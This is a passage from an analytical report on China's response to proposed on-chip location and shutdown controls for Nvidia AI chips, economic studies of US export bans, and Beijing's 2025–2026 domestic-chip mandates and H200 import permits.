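Yuyuan Tantian cited American research by name, relying mainly on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Onni Aarne, one of its authors, later co-wrote the proposal for security processors that rival states could trust. Yuyuan Tantian repeated the report's finding that leading AI chips already had many of the functions needed for on-chip controls. It also noted the report's suggestion that Washington could reward cooperative companies with looser export rules, including for "low-risk Chinese customers". From these two points, it argued that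 if Washington might relax export rules for chips with built-in controls, its decision to allow H20 sales was itself suspicious.

This is a problem for supporters who want to replace bans with controls. They expect buyers to see an export licence as relief, but a buyer who knows that controls are replacing bans may take the licence as a sign that the chip contains one. Being open about what the control does would reduce this problem, and making a chip for only one country would worsen it.

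Chinese commentators also conflated location checks with remote shutdown, with some justification. Yuyuan Tantian said that Representative Foster wanted both. Ma and Wu (2025) similarly report in the Global Times article *警惕！芯片安装“后门”，招数不少* that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. A week after the Yuyuan Tantian article, Zeng (2025) wrote in the Xinhua article *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* that the Chip Security Act could "potentially allow remote disabling". The bill's only immediate requirement was location verification, though its first version left room for stronger mechanisms.

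Nvidia could do little to disprove the suspicion. Ma and Wu quote Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that the H20's design was mostly secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed, so nobody could verify the chip quickly by taking it apart. The Global Times's experts suggested that American agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge, in which case even an honest denial from Nvidia would not show that the chip was safe.

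### What officials told Chinese buyers

By mid-August officials were pressing Chinese companies directly, but accounts of how hard they pressed differ. *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reported that the CAC and other agencies called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and smaller companies and asked why they needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones. Reuters' sources said the companies had not been ordered to stop buying Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described written notices that discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work. The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases altogether.

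The difference between advice and an order may not have mattered much, because Chinese regulators often use "window guidance", informal instructions that companies follow without a published rule. According to Schneider and Zhang, one data-centre operator told the Financial Times that buying H20s when Chinese alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect".

Officials also told companies that they were worried about information leaks. One worry, according to Reuters' source, was that the documents Nvidia collected from customers for US government review might contain sensitive data, such as details of those customers' own clients. That risk came from the export-licensing system, so a company could face it even with a chip that had no on-chip controls.

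### Competing explanations

The CAC's stated reasons are evidence of its motives, but governments often give a respectable reason for something they want to do for other reasons. At least five explanations for the complaint are plausible, and each, if true, should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Fear of on-chip controls | Officials inspect the firmware, restrict H20s already running, and relent if Nvidia satisfies them |
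| Anger at American remarks | Pressure starts soon after the remarks and had no earlier equivalent |
| Trade bargaining | Pressure eases when Washington offers something in return |
| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Pressure predates the proposed controls, and officials steer buyers to Chinese chips |
| A habit of security reviews | Regulators make similar complaints about chips that nobody has proposed to track |

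Protection is the best-supported explanation, because Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases long before the 2025 bills. In September 2024, Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*, relayed a Bloomberg report that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the chip. The CNAS report was already public by then, but Meyer's account gives no security motive. Two months before that guidance, China's economic planning agency had issued efficiency standards for data centres. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the H20 performs 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, below the energy-saving threshold of 0.5. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says such rules technically barred new H20 installations, even if officials didn't enforce them. Yuyuan Tantian concluded that the H20 was not green, advanced or safe, and the first two complaints would have applied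 without any American proposal to track chips.

China's record of security reviews explains the form the complaint took. The CAC began reviewing Micron, an American memory-chip maker, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains, and companies outside critical infrastructure became wary of the chips. In 2024 a cybersecurity association with official backing called for a review of Intel, but the government had taken no substantial action by the time it summoned Nvidia. Beijing evidently didn't need a tracking bill to question an American chip's security. But Micron's formal review led to a restriction within seven weeks, so the milder handling of Nvidia suggests that officials wanted to keep their options open.

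The Financial Times linked China's opposition to the H20 to remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 15 July he said on CNBC that the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, the newspaper reported that senior Chinese leaders found this "insulting", partly because it recalled the Opium Wars, and that three agencies then looked for ways to reduce purchases. Notebookcheck, summarising the same account, says that the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to halt new orders within a week of the remarks. If so, the instructions came before the summons and probably before the AI Action Plan.

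The timing fits, and Lutnick's remarks may well have made the reaction stronger. But they cannot explain the guidance of September 2024, which came before them. Apart from any insult, Lutnick had said openly that H20 sales were meant to keep China dependent on American technology, which gave a government committed to self-sufficiency a sound reason to refuse them.

The summons also came two days after American and Chinese negotiators finished trade talks in Stockholm. Lutnick had suggested that the H20 licences were part of a deal for Chinese rare earths, but China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the licences. Schneider and Zhang suggest that by finding fault with the chip, Chinese diplomats could avoid treating the licences as a concession and hold out for something better, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools. The pressure did not ease after Washington licensed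 the H20, which is evidence against the complaint being only a bargaining tactic. That evidence is weaker if Beijing was holding out for memory or tools, which Washington didn't offer.

Fear of the controls themselves is harder to rule out. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, reports that sources close to the CAC described the summons as a warning that Washington might someday threaten China's security by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. The regulator's demand for documents fits a real inquiry. But Nvidia had been selling the H20 in China since late 2023, and a government that expected a shutdown would worry about every chip already running. Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities discouraged H20 use in sensitive work, which fits that concern. For ordinary commercial data centres, the reports describe pressure against new purchases but no order to unplug existing chips. This looks more like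 industrial policy than alarm, although even an alarmed government might have left the chips running because it had too few replacements.

Beijing may also have complained to discourage Washington from mandating on-chip controls, even if it had little fear of the H20 itself. OODA Loop's *China Draws Red Lines on US Chip Tracking With Nvidia Meeting* relays Bloomberg's report that analysts saw Washington's tracking plans as the main target. Schneider and Zhang think the security agencies wanted Nvidia to fight the bills in Congress, and Nvidia's blog post did argue against kill switches. If that was the aim, Beijing had a reason to exaggerate how badly it would react to a mandate, so its complaint is poor evidence of what it would do once one had passed.

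Different agencies probably had different motives. The security services may have feared the controls while industrial planners wanted customers for Huawei, and the summons served both aims. The episode best fits political use, of the three ways a control could raise self-sufficiency, because officials used a proposed control to argue for a policy they already favoured. Pressure on H20 buyers would probably have returned in 2025 without the Chip Security Act, but the act strengthened the CAC's public argument by letting it cite American lawmakers.

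### What happened to H20 orders

Many observers expected the complaint to have little commercial effect. After Washington's reversal, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion according to Asia Times. Chen expected sales to remain strong. Schneider and Zhang wrote that the warnings "certainly won't stop AI firms from spending billions on Nvidia chips".

In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*). Actual revenue was about $50 million, or 1 per cent of that, which is roughly 4,000 chips at the $12,000 a chip implied by the TSMC order. According to TrendForce, Kress said large orders never came because of geopolitical tension and growing competition in China.

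The change is real, but it's hard to attribute much of it to the public complaint. The private instructions may have started before the summons, and US policy was also unsettled. The US government expected 15 per cent of Nvidia's H20 revenue but had not put the arrangement into a regulation by late August, and Nvidia warned investors that any such demand could bring lawsuits and raise its costs. The security argument probably had its clearest effect on the guidance about government and national-security work, where American chips also mattered least. Nvidia said that the Chinese government had never relied on American chips for its operations.

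Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the CAC told companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D for workstations, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) noted that the instruction came days after Beijing found Nvidia in breach of antitrust law. Within two months, Beijing had used cybersecurity, energy efficiency and competition law against the same company. Even if the United States had dropped its tracking plans, Beijing could still have used the energy efficiency and competition arguments.

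Nvidia's lost sales are also weak evidence of how much China was producing, and Reuters noted that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment were still limiting output. Schneider and Zhang cite a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, so some companies were giving up better hardware before they had a full substitute. The lost orders may have encouraged Chinese chipmakers to invest, but any resulting factories would have opened much later and would be hard to distinguish from those already planned.

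### The security argument in 2026

The complaint had no visible effect on American plans. Rhodium Group noted amendments to the Chip Security Act that favoured physical audits before the CAC summoned Nvidia, so the complaint did not cause that softening. Later versions of the bill disclaimed any requirement for kill switches, which addressed a fear Chinese commentators had expressed, but Nvidia was also lobbying for that change.

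When Beijing denounced the three American chip measures in July 2026, it was already controlling H200 purchases through import permits, so it had less need of a security complaint to discourage buyers. In its August forecast to investors, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, but because both governments were restricting sales, the forecast is almost no evidence of how Chinese buyers feel about tracking.

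If fear of tracking was the main cause of the CAC's 2025 complaint about the H20, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software should have provoked a stronger reaction. The complaint concerned a function that Nvidia said did not exist, whereas Fleet Intelligence can identify and locate processors. Yet Beijing does not appear to have issued another public summons over it. This is only weak evidence that fear of tracking was not the main cause, because Nvidia first offered the software as an option and was selling few accelerators in China that could run it.

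Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require foreign neoclouds to use the software could revive the argument. Reber's defence in 2025 depended on the difference between optional software and a control imposed on the customer, and the software is no longer optional for these companies. The requirement also affects Chinese companies that rent Nvidia computing power in places such as Malaysia. If they move their work to Chinese chips even though they could use other overseas processors on similar terms without the software, that would be better evidence of fear than anything Beijing said about the H20.

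## Studies of what export bans did to Chinese chip development

Export bans have kept American technology from Chinese companies long enough for economists to measure the response. Their results give a rough upper limit on how much on-chip controls would speed up domestic substitution, because a rule that leaves a chip on sale should normally encourage substitutes less than a ban does. The best evidence indicates that restricted companies turned to Chinese suppliers. Findings are mixed on whether these companies also did more research, and almost no study measures chip production.

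Most of these studies use the Entity List, a US Commerce Department register of foreign companies and institutions that American exporters need a licence to supply. Officials usually refuse the licence. The list includes Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Commerce added no more than 25 Chinese companies in any year before 2018 but has added an average of 140 a year since, so economists have many cases to compare.

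These studies usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an outcome among restricted companies with the change over the same years among similar unrestricted ones. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, the difference between the two changes is the restriction's effect.

Subsidies are the main threat to that assumption in China. Washington often restricts companies that Beijing wants to support, and if a company receives new subsidies in the year it is listed, the comparison attributes their effects to the listing. The method also can't detect pressure that affects the whole country equally. If the October 2022 bans frightened every Chinese chip buyer to the same degree, restricted and unrestricted companies would change together and the measured effect would be zero.

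### Supplier switching

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, provides the best evidence that bans redirect purchases. It matches 92 restricted Chinese companies to their suppliers and follows the companies from three years before each restriction to three years after. The companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and formed more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so Chinese suppliers seem largely to have replaced the American ones.

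However, these data count relationships rather than money spent, so a chipmaker that tries out one Chinese machine counts the same as one that equips a whole factory with them. Some of the lost American business also went to third countries. Revenue rose at non-American companies that already supplied the restricted firms. Crosignani and colleagues cite the Dutch toolmaker ASML as an example, which sold more machines to China until its government intervened.

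American suppliers also went further than the law required. After Commerce restricted one of their Chinese customers, they ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese companies that had not been targeted, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China. They may have feared further restrictions, or liability if a customer passed goods on to a restricted company. The customers they dropped then also had a reason to look for Chinese suppliers. Some of those customers may be in the study's comparison group, in which case the study understates how much the bans encouraged domestic purchasing.

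### Research and patents

Studies reach conflicting results on research and patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds large increases after a 2007 US rule. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also report increases among publicly traded companies on the Entity List. But *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, finds that companies on the list filed fewer patents, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase in research spending.

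| Study | Sample | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10,382 Chinese importers, 2000–2013 | Importers of products that US officials dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49.1%; patent applications up 41.3% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Publicly traded manufacturers | Difference-in-differences with staggered listings | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
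| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Publicly traded companies, 2017–2022 | Difference-in-differences with staggered listings | Patent applications and research input up |
| Cao and colleagues | About 28,000 patenting companies, including 182 on the Entity List, 2006–2021 | Unlisted companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
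| Hayakawa and Yang | Chinese companies, 2015–2022 | Matched unlisted companies | No increase in research spending or intensity |

Liu and colleagues use the most convincing comparison group. The 2007 rule required a licence when an American exporter knew, or should have known, that certain products were going to military users in China. Officials proposed to cover 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so the economists could compare importers of the 59 covered categories with importers of the 18 dropped ones.

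Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the loss. The importers did more research, both on the technologies they had lost and on others. Their Chinese suppliers filed 361 per cent more patent applications related to the controlled products, but the absolute increase was small, at 0.07 applications per supplier a year from a base of about 0.02.

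The increase in research spending is also fragile. It loses statistical significance when Liu and colleagues match the importers more closely on size, growth and earlier research, although the patent results hold up. The supplier result depends on tax records that begin in 2014, so some of these companies may have become suppliers only after the rule. Because officials kept the products with the clearest military use, Beijing had its own reasons to fund substitutes for them. Private companies accounted for most of the increase, so a programme for state-owned firms is an unlikely explanation, but grants and tax breaks remain possible ones.

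The Entity List studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Research intensity is normally research spending divided by revenue, so it rises when revenue falls, even if research spending doesn't change. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) estimate in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing reduced revenue by 35 per cent in the first year. If research spending stayed the same, a revenue fall of only 14 per cent would account for nearly all of the 16.58 per cent rise in intensity.

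Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of invention, because companies file patents where they hope to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad because US restrictions shrank their American market. Some of that decline could therefore reflect fewer plans to sell abroad rather than fewer inventions. The same study finds that American applicants filed 12 to 40 per cent fewer patents in China in restricted fields, so less American technology may have been reaching China through patents.

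Cao and colleagues offer the most useful explanation for the mixed results. The fall in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners filed more patents after they were listed, and those with the most earlier patents suffered less. Chinese companies in fields that supplied technology to the restricted firms filed slightly more patents, while those in fields that used the restricted firms' technology filed fewer. Restrictions therefore seem to make domestic invention more attractive while cutting off knowledge that helps it, and which effect is larger depends on how much a company relied on American inventors.

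Researchers still can't easily separate subsidies that Beijing paid because of a listing from those it would have paid anyway, and the two may be linked. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* names government subsidies as one way that listing increased research. Albertson and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that listing made Chinese subsidies more effective because it signalled to lenders which companies mattered.

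Their own results are evidence against the idea that a ban makes its target stronger. Among 149 listed companies, revenue fell by 58 per cent on average over five years, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. Revenue fell sooner in electronics and computing. Listing did not significantly affect solvency, but the sample includes only companies that kept reporting for at least three years, so it leaves out any that failed quickly. The average company had revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million) before it was listed, so the results are a poor guide to a company as large as Huawei. They also don't show what happened to China's total output, because unlisted Chinese rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales.

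### Chip bans and tool bans

A ban on selling chips to China removes a competitor for Chinese chip designers. When Nvidia cannot sell its best accelerators there, Huawei gains customers who would have preferred Nvidia, along with revenue and feedback on its software. A ban on chipmaking tools helps Chinese toolmakers in the same way and gives China a stronger reason to manufacture its own chips, but it also makes it harder for Chinese factories to produce them, including Huawei's.

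*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses trade data to separate the effects of bans on chips from those of bans on chipmaking tools. It covers monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, tools and materials between January 2017 and August 2024. US controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21 per cent. They had no statistically significant effect on American exports of chipmaking tools, while tool exports from other countries rose by 66.2 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. Exports from the European Union rose by 139 per cent and from Japan by 65 per cent.

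These foreign machines probably helped China make more chips at home, but buying them did not make it more self-sufficient in chipmaking tools. Some of the purchases may have been stockpiling ahead of the controls that Japan and the Netherlands introduced during 2023. The broad trade categories also don't separate machines for leading-edge chips from those for older ones, which China was buying for long-planned factories. The increase is therefore better evidence that other countries' sales can weaken one country's ban than that the ban caused China's factories to expand.

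How much a chip ban protects Chinese designers also depends on who else can sell. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants fewer export controls, models a complete break in chip trade between the United States and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion of that, while South Korean companies would gain $21 billion and European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies $41 billion combined.

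Long's estimate covers every kind of chip. China has few other foreign suppliers of accelerators, so its own designers should capture a larger share of the lost sales in that market, if someone can manufacture their chips. CSIS concludes that the tool controls have, for now, kept Chinese factories from producing anything more advanced than 7-nanometre chips, which are several generations behind TSMC's best. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and cites a forecast that it will fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. These figures suggest that Huawei can fill only part of the market a chip ban opens up, although Nvidia is growing so quickly that Chinese output could rise even as its share falls.

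Huawei's past output is a poor measure of how many chips Chinese factories can make. Rhodium Group reports estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 Ascend chips to more than 700,000. The higher figures include processors that TSMC made in Taiwan and Huawei obtained through two obscure Chinese companies. Anyone who counted those as domestic production would conclude that the ban on chipmaking tools had done little to hold China back.

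Tool bans have opposing effects on Chinese toolmakers, too. When the United States extended its controls in December 2024, it put Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, on the Entity List. Naura said the listing would not materially affect its business. Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New US Export Curbs* (2024) cites an industry analyst who expected the controls to slow the development of Chinese equipment but also force its makers to develop components they used to buy abroad.

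A government that wants to slow China's chip industry could therefore reasonably lift a chip ban and keep a tool ban. Rhodium Group sees this reasoning behind the Trump administration's 2025 decision to license the H20, and notes that Nvidia would also want the tool controls to stay because they hold back Huawei. On-chip controls are more like chip bans than tool bans, because they could change Chinese demand for domestic accelerators but would not affect SMIC's ability to make them.

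### China's targets from 2014 and 2015

China set out to make its own chips well before the 2022 bans. It issued a national plan for integrated circuits in 2014 and the broader Made in China 2025 programme in 2015. CSIS estimates that the government has since put about $150 billion into the effort. The bans therefore cannot have prompted China to seek self-sufficiency, though they could have changed its pace.

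The official targets for 2025 allow a rough check, using CSIS's figures:

| Domestic share of the Chinese market | Before the controls | Target for 2025 | Reached in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Not given | 70% | About 30% |
| Chipmaking tools | 10–15% | 30% | 35% |

China missed its chip target by 40 percentage points and beat its target for tools. The bans may still have helped Chinese chip development, because China might have fallen even further short without them. The contrast between chips and tools fits the difference between the two kinds of ban. Chinese toolmakers gained customers who could no longer rely on American machines, while chip factories lost some of the best equipment. But the 70 per cent chip target was also extremely ambitious, and a country can build simpler tools for older factories without being able to make a competitive accelerator.

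The jump in the domestic share of chipmaking tools is CSIS's best evidence that bans accelerated the programme. State support began in 2014, but the share was still only 10 to 15 per cent in 2021 because Chinese chipmakers preferred better foreign machines. It then rose to 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. CSIS argues that the government had urged companies to buy Chinese for decades, with disappointing results, until the threat of a cut-off gave them their own reason to do so. This is plausible and fits the supplier switching in the New York Fed study.

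The timing alone can't establish how much the bans contributed. Beijing also pressed chipmakers to buy domestic tools, reportedly requiring that half the equipment in new capacity be Chinese, and some of the toolmakers it had funded since 2014 may have become good enough to compete anyway. China's self-sufficiency in tools rose 20 to 25 percentage points since 2021, which is the most the bans could have added, and they very likely added less. CSIS acknowledges that there are no comprehensive data on the pace of localization and does not estimate what would have happened without the bans.

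CSIS's other figures are less persuasive. It says Chinese chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the controls began, but the controls took effect only in October. If output had been flat until then, it would have had to drop by about 40 per cent in the rest of the year to bring the annual total down by 9.8 per cent, so something else must explain much of the fall.

Rhodium Group also believes that the October 2022 controls were a turning point that "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. It thinks the United States might have kept China dependent on American AI technology without them. This is a judgement about Chinese politics, unsupported by a statistical estimate. It fits the reported change in buyers' behaviour better than a claim that nothing changed, but it may overstate Washington's influence on a programme that already had money and targets.

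Research data suggest that China's shift towards self-reliance began before the broad chip bans of 2022. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) linked Chinese patents to scientific papers that used the same technical phrases. Papers from China supplied 1 per cent of those links in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 it was also ahead in semiconductors. For ideas less than ten years old, the share that first appeared in Chinese research rose from 7 to 46 per cent. The study covers scientific ideas and doesn't measure whether factories can use them, but its results make it hard to treat China's growing independence as mainly a response to the bans.

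The evidence supports a modest version of CSIS's claim. The bans probably led reluctant chipmakers to adopt Chinese tools several years earlier than they otherwise would have, mostly in factories for older chips. The bans could have either raised or lowered China's output of advanced accelerators, because the chip ban increased demand for Chinese accelerators while the tool ban made them harder to produce.

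### Which findings could apply to on-chip controls

The findings about exporters' caution are the most likely to apply to on-chip controls, because they don't depend on a product disappearing from the market. American exporters dropped lawful Chinese customers when dealing with them became risky. The 2007 rule applied only to sales for military use, but many exporters could not tell who was connected to the Chinese military and avoided doubtful sales altogether. If a tracking law punished exporters for diverted chips, they might also turn away small or unfamiliar foreign buyers, who would then face something close to a ban.

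A location check could instead make exporters more confident about such buyers, as the Foundation for American Innovation expects. The outcome would depend on the penalties for exporters and on whether Commerce accepted a passed check as proof that they had done enough.

The findings about research and patents apply poorly to on-chip controls. Liu and colleagues studied importers that lost most of their supply of the controlled products and had to find a substitute, redesign their own products or do without. A company that can still buy an accelerator with a location check doesn't have to do any of these. Huawei would not get Nvidia's customers automatically, as it does under a ban. It would have to persuade them that the check was worse than switching suppliers, which would be easier if the control allowed chips to be disabled remotely.

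The evidence on bans does apply to smuggled chips, because a Chinese company that can no longer get them due to verification is in the same position as it would be under a perfectly enforced ban.

None of the studies covers a case in which the US replaced a ban with a control. Rhodium Group predicted in July 2025 that Chinese companies would keep investing in Huawei's technology even if H20 sales resumed, because the previous three years had taught them to prepare for another cut-off. It also pointed out that if the US relaxes its rules whenever Chinese chips improve, the Chinese government has one more reason to improve them. If Rhodium Group is right, replacing a ban with a location check would not remove all the pressure the ban put on China to develop its own chips.

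## China's domestic-chip mandates and import permits

Beijing can steer buyers towards Chinese chips by raising security complaints about foreign ones, but it can also tell factories and data centres what to buy or block imports of a foreign chip. It did both between late 2025 and late 2026, when no American law required on-chip controls. Its decisions in that period are good evidence of how much protection Chinese chipmakers would get without such controls.

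### Rules for factories and state-funded data centres

Beijing publishes its broad plans but usually gives chip buyers their instructions in private. Most of what outsiders know about those instructions comes from unnamed people in the industry, so the exact terms are uncertain.

| Measure | Who it binds | How officials enforce it | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent equipment rule | Chipmakers that need state approval for new capacity | They reject applications that fall short, with some exceptions | No |
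| State data-centre instruction | New data centres with any state funding | They order unfinished projects to remove or cancel foreign chips | No |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | Ministries and local governments | Budgets and later, more detailed policies | Yes |
| H200 import permits | Companies that want to bring the chip into mainland China | They approve or refuse each request | No |

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials had been telling chipmakers to prove, through their purchasing tenders, that at least half the equipment in any new capacity would be Chinese. Officials were more flexible about advanced production lines because Chinese toolmakers could not yet supply everything those lines needed.

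This rule raises the domestic share of chipmaking tools regardless of what happens to accelerators. A location check in an Nvidia chip gives no further reason to buy Chinese machines to factory managers who already have to buy them. The rule could even hold back chip production for a while if the Chinese machines are less reliable, which may be why officials make exceptions. Any estimate of how much on-chip controls add to self-sufficiency in tools should therefore assume that it would keep rising without them.

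In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had instructed new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. It was unclear whether the instruction applied in every province, but it could cover a large part of the market because state funding is common in Chinese data centres.

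China's order to remove installed chips was strictest for projects that had barely started and most lenient for those close to opening. This suggests that the government wanted to give Chinese chipmakers customers without wasting too much finished work. A government worried about sabotage would be more concerned about data centres that were already running or soon would be.

The five-year plan is much less specific. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in several technologies, including integrated circuits. Unlike the targets for 2025, the proposals gave no percentage for chip self-sufficiency. They show ministries and provinces that spending on Chinese chips will be welcome for another five years, but they do not forbid any company to buy from Nvidia.

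### The H200 from December 2025 to December 2026

The H200 was a harder case for Beijing because Washington was offering a chip that China's leading AI companies badly wanted. Washington introduced case-by-case licensing in January 2026, a month after President Trump agreed to the H200 sales. The policy also covered AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

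The offer came with several conditions, none of which was an on-chip control. According to Tom's Hardware, each H200 would go from TSMC to the United States for inspection, and the US government would collect a 25 per cent duty there before the chip went on to China. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) adds that an independent tester in the United States had to verify the chip's performance and security, and that the Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers.

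Beijing did not answer publicly. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that officials had called in technology companies while reviewing the offer. In mid-January, Reuters reported that customs officers had told their agents the H200 was not allowed into the country. By the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand of the chips for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, with the conditions still unsettled.

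Those approvals led to almost no deliveries for half a year. In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China, and that it was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, telling Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

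Beijing was loosening its policy by then. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they said how many they needed and why. Officials had not settled the total, but it might be less than 200,000. For comparison, a large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

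The first sizeable deliveries of H200 chips came in August. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had received 10,000 each and that other companies could follow. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that several large internet companies had about 10,000 each by early November and that about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

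On 19 November the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the Commerce Department's licensing records, which show how much the two governments' limits differed. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives combined totals for Nvidia and AMD chips, and CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months.

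| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sellers asked Washington to approve | 3.4 million |
| Washington approved | More than 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Beijing's planned quota in July | Possibly under 200,000 |
| ByteDance and Tencent received by August | About 20,000 |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products (the family that includes the H200) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Even at the weaker H20's price of about $12,000, that revenue would cover only 200,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sold, or the stockpile was smaller than reported. Kress's own description of the $2.4 billion is more reliable than that of Faisal, who describes it as revenue from less advanced chips.

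On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. A stockpile of undelivered chips would be enough to explain it, but Washington had also tightened its rules on overseas data centres the day before. Asked about the halt, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China had already stated its position on American chips many times, according to TMTPost's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应*.

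As of early December, the chips in Hong Kong could perhaps still enter the mainland if Beijing approved them and Washington left their licences in place.

### Rationing by use

To get a permit from Beijing, companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. According to AsiaOne's article on the stockpile, officials allowed the H200 for training AI models but wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, the work of running a trained model. Training a large model uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, so it depends heavily on fast links and mature software, where Nvidia is strongest. Inference is easier to spread over many slower chips.

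The permits therefore let in foreign chips for the job that Chinese chips did worst and kept the rest of the market for Chinese companies. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes analysts who called the July policy a "middle-ground solution" to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told the newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports a similar view from Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

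Beijing is evidently willing to compromise on self-sufficiency, since it admitted some American chips when its AI companies ran short of computing power. But for most of 2026, when the H200 could legally be sold to China, the Chinese government kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, even though Chinese companies were asking for more and had few good alternatives. This is strong evidence against the idea that Chinese demand for domestic accelerators depends mainly on American restrictions.

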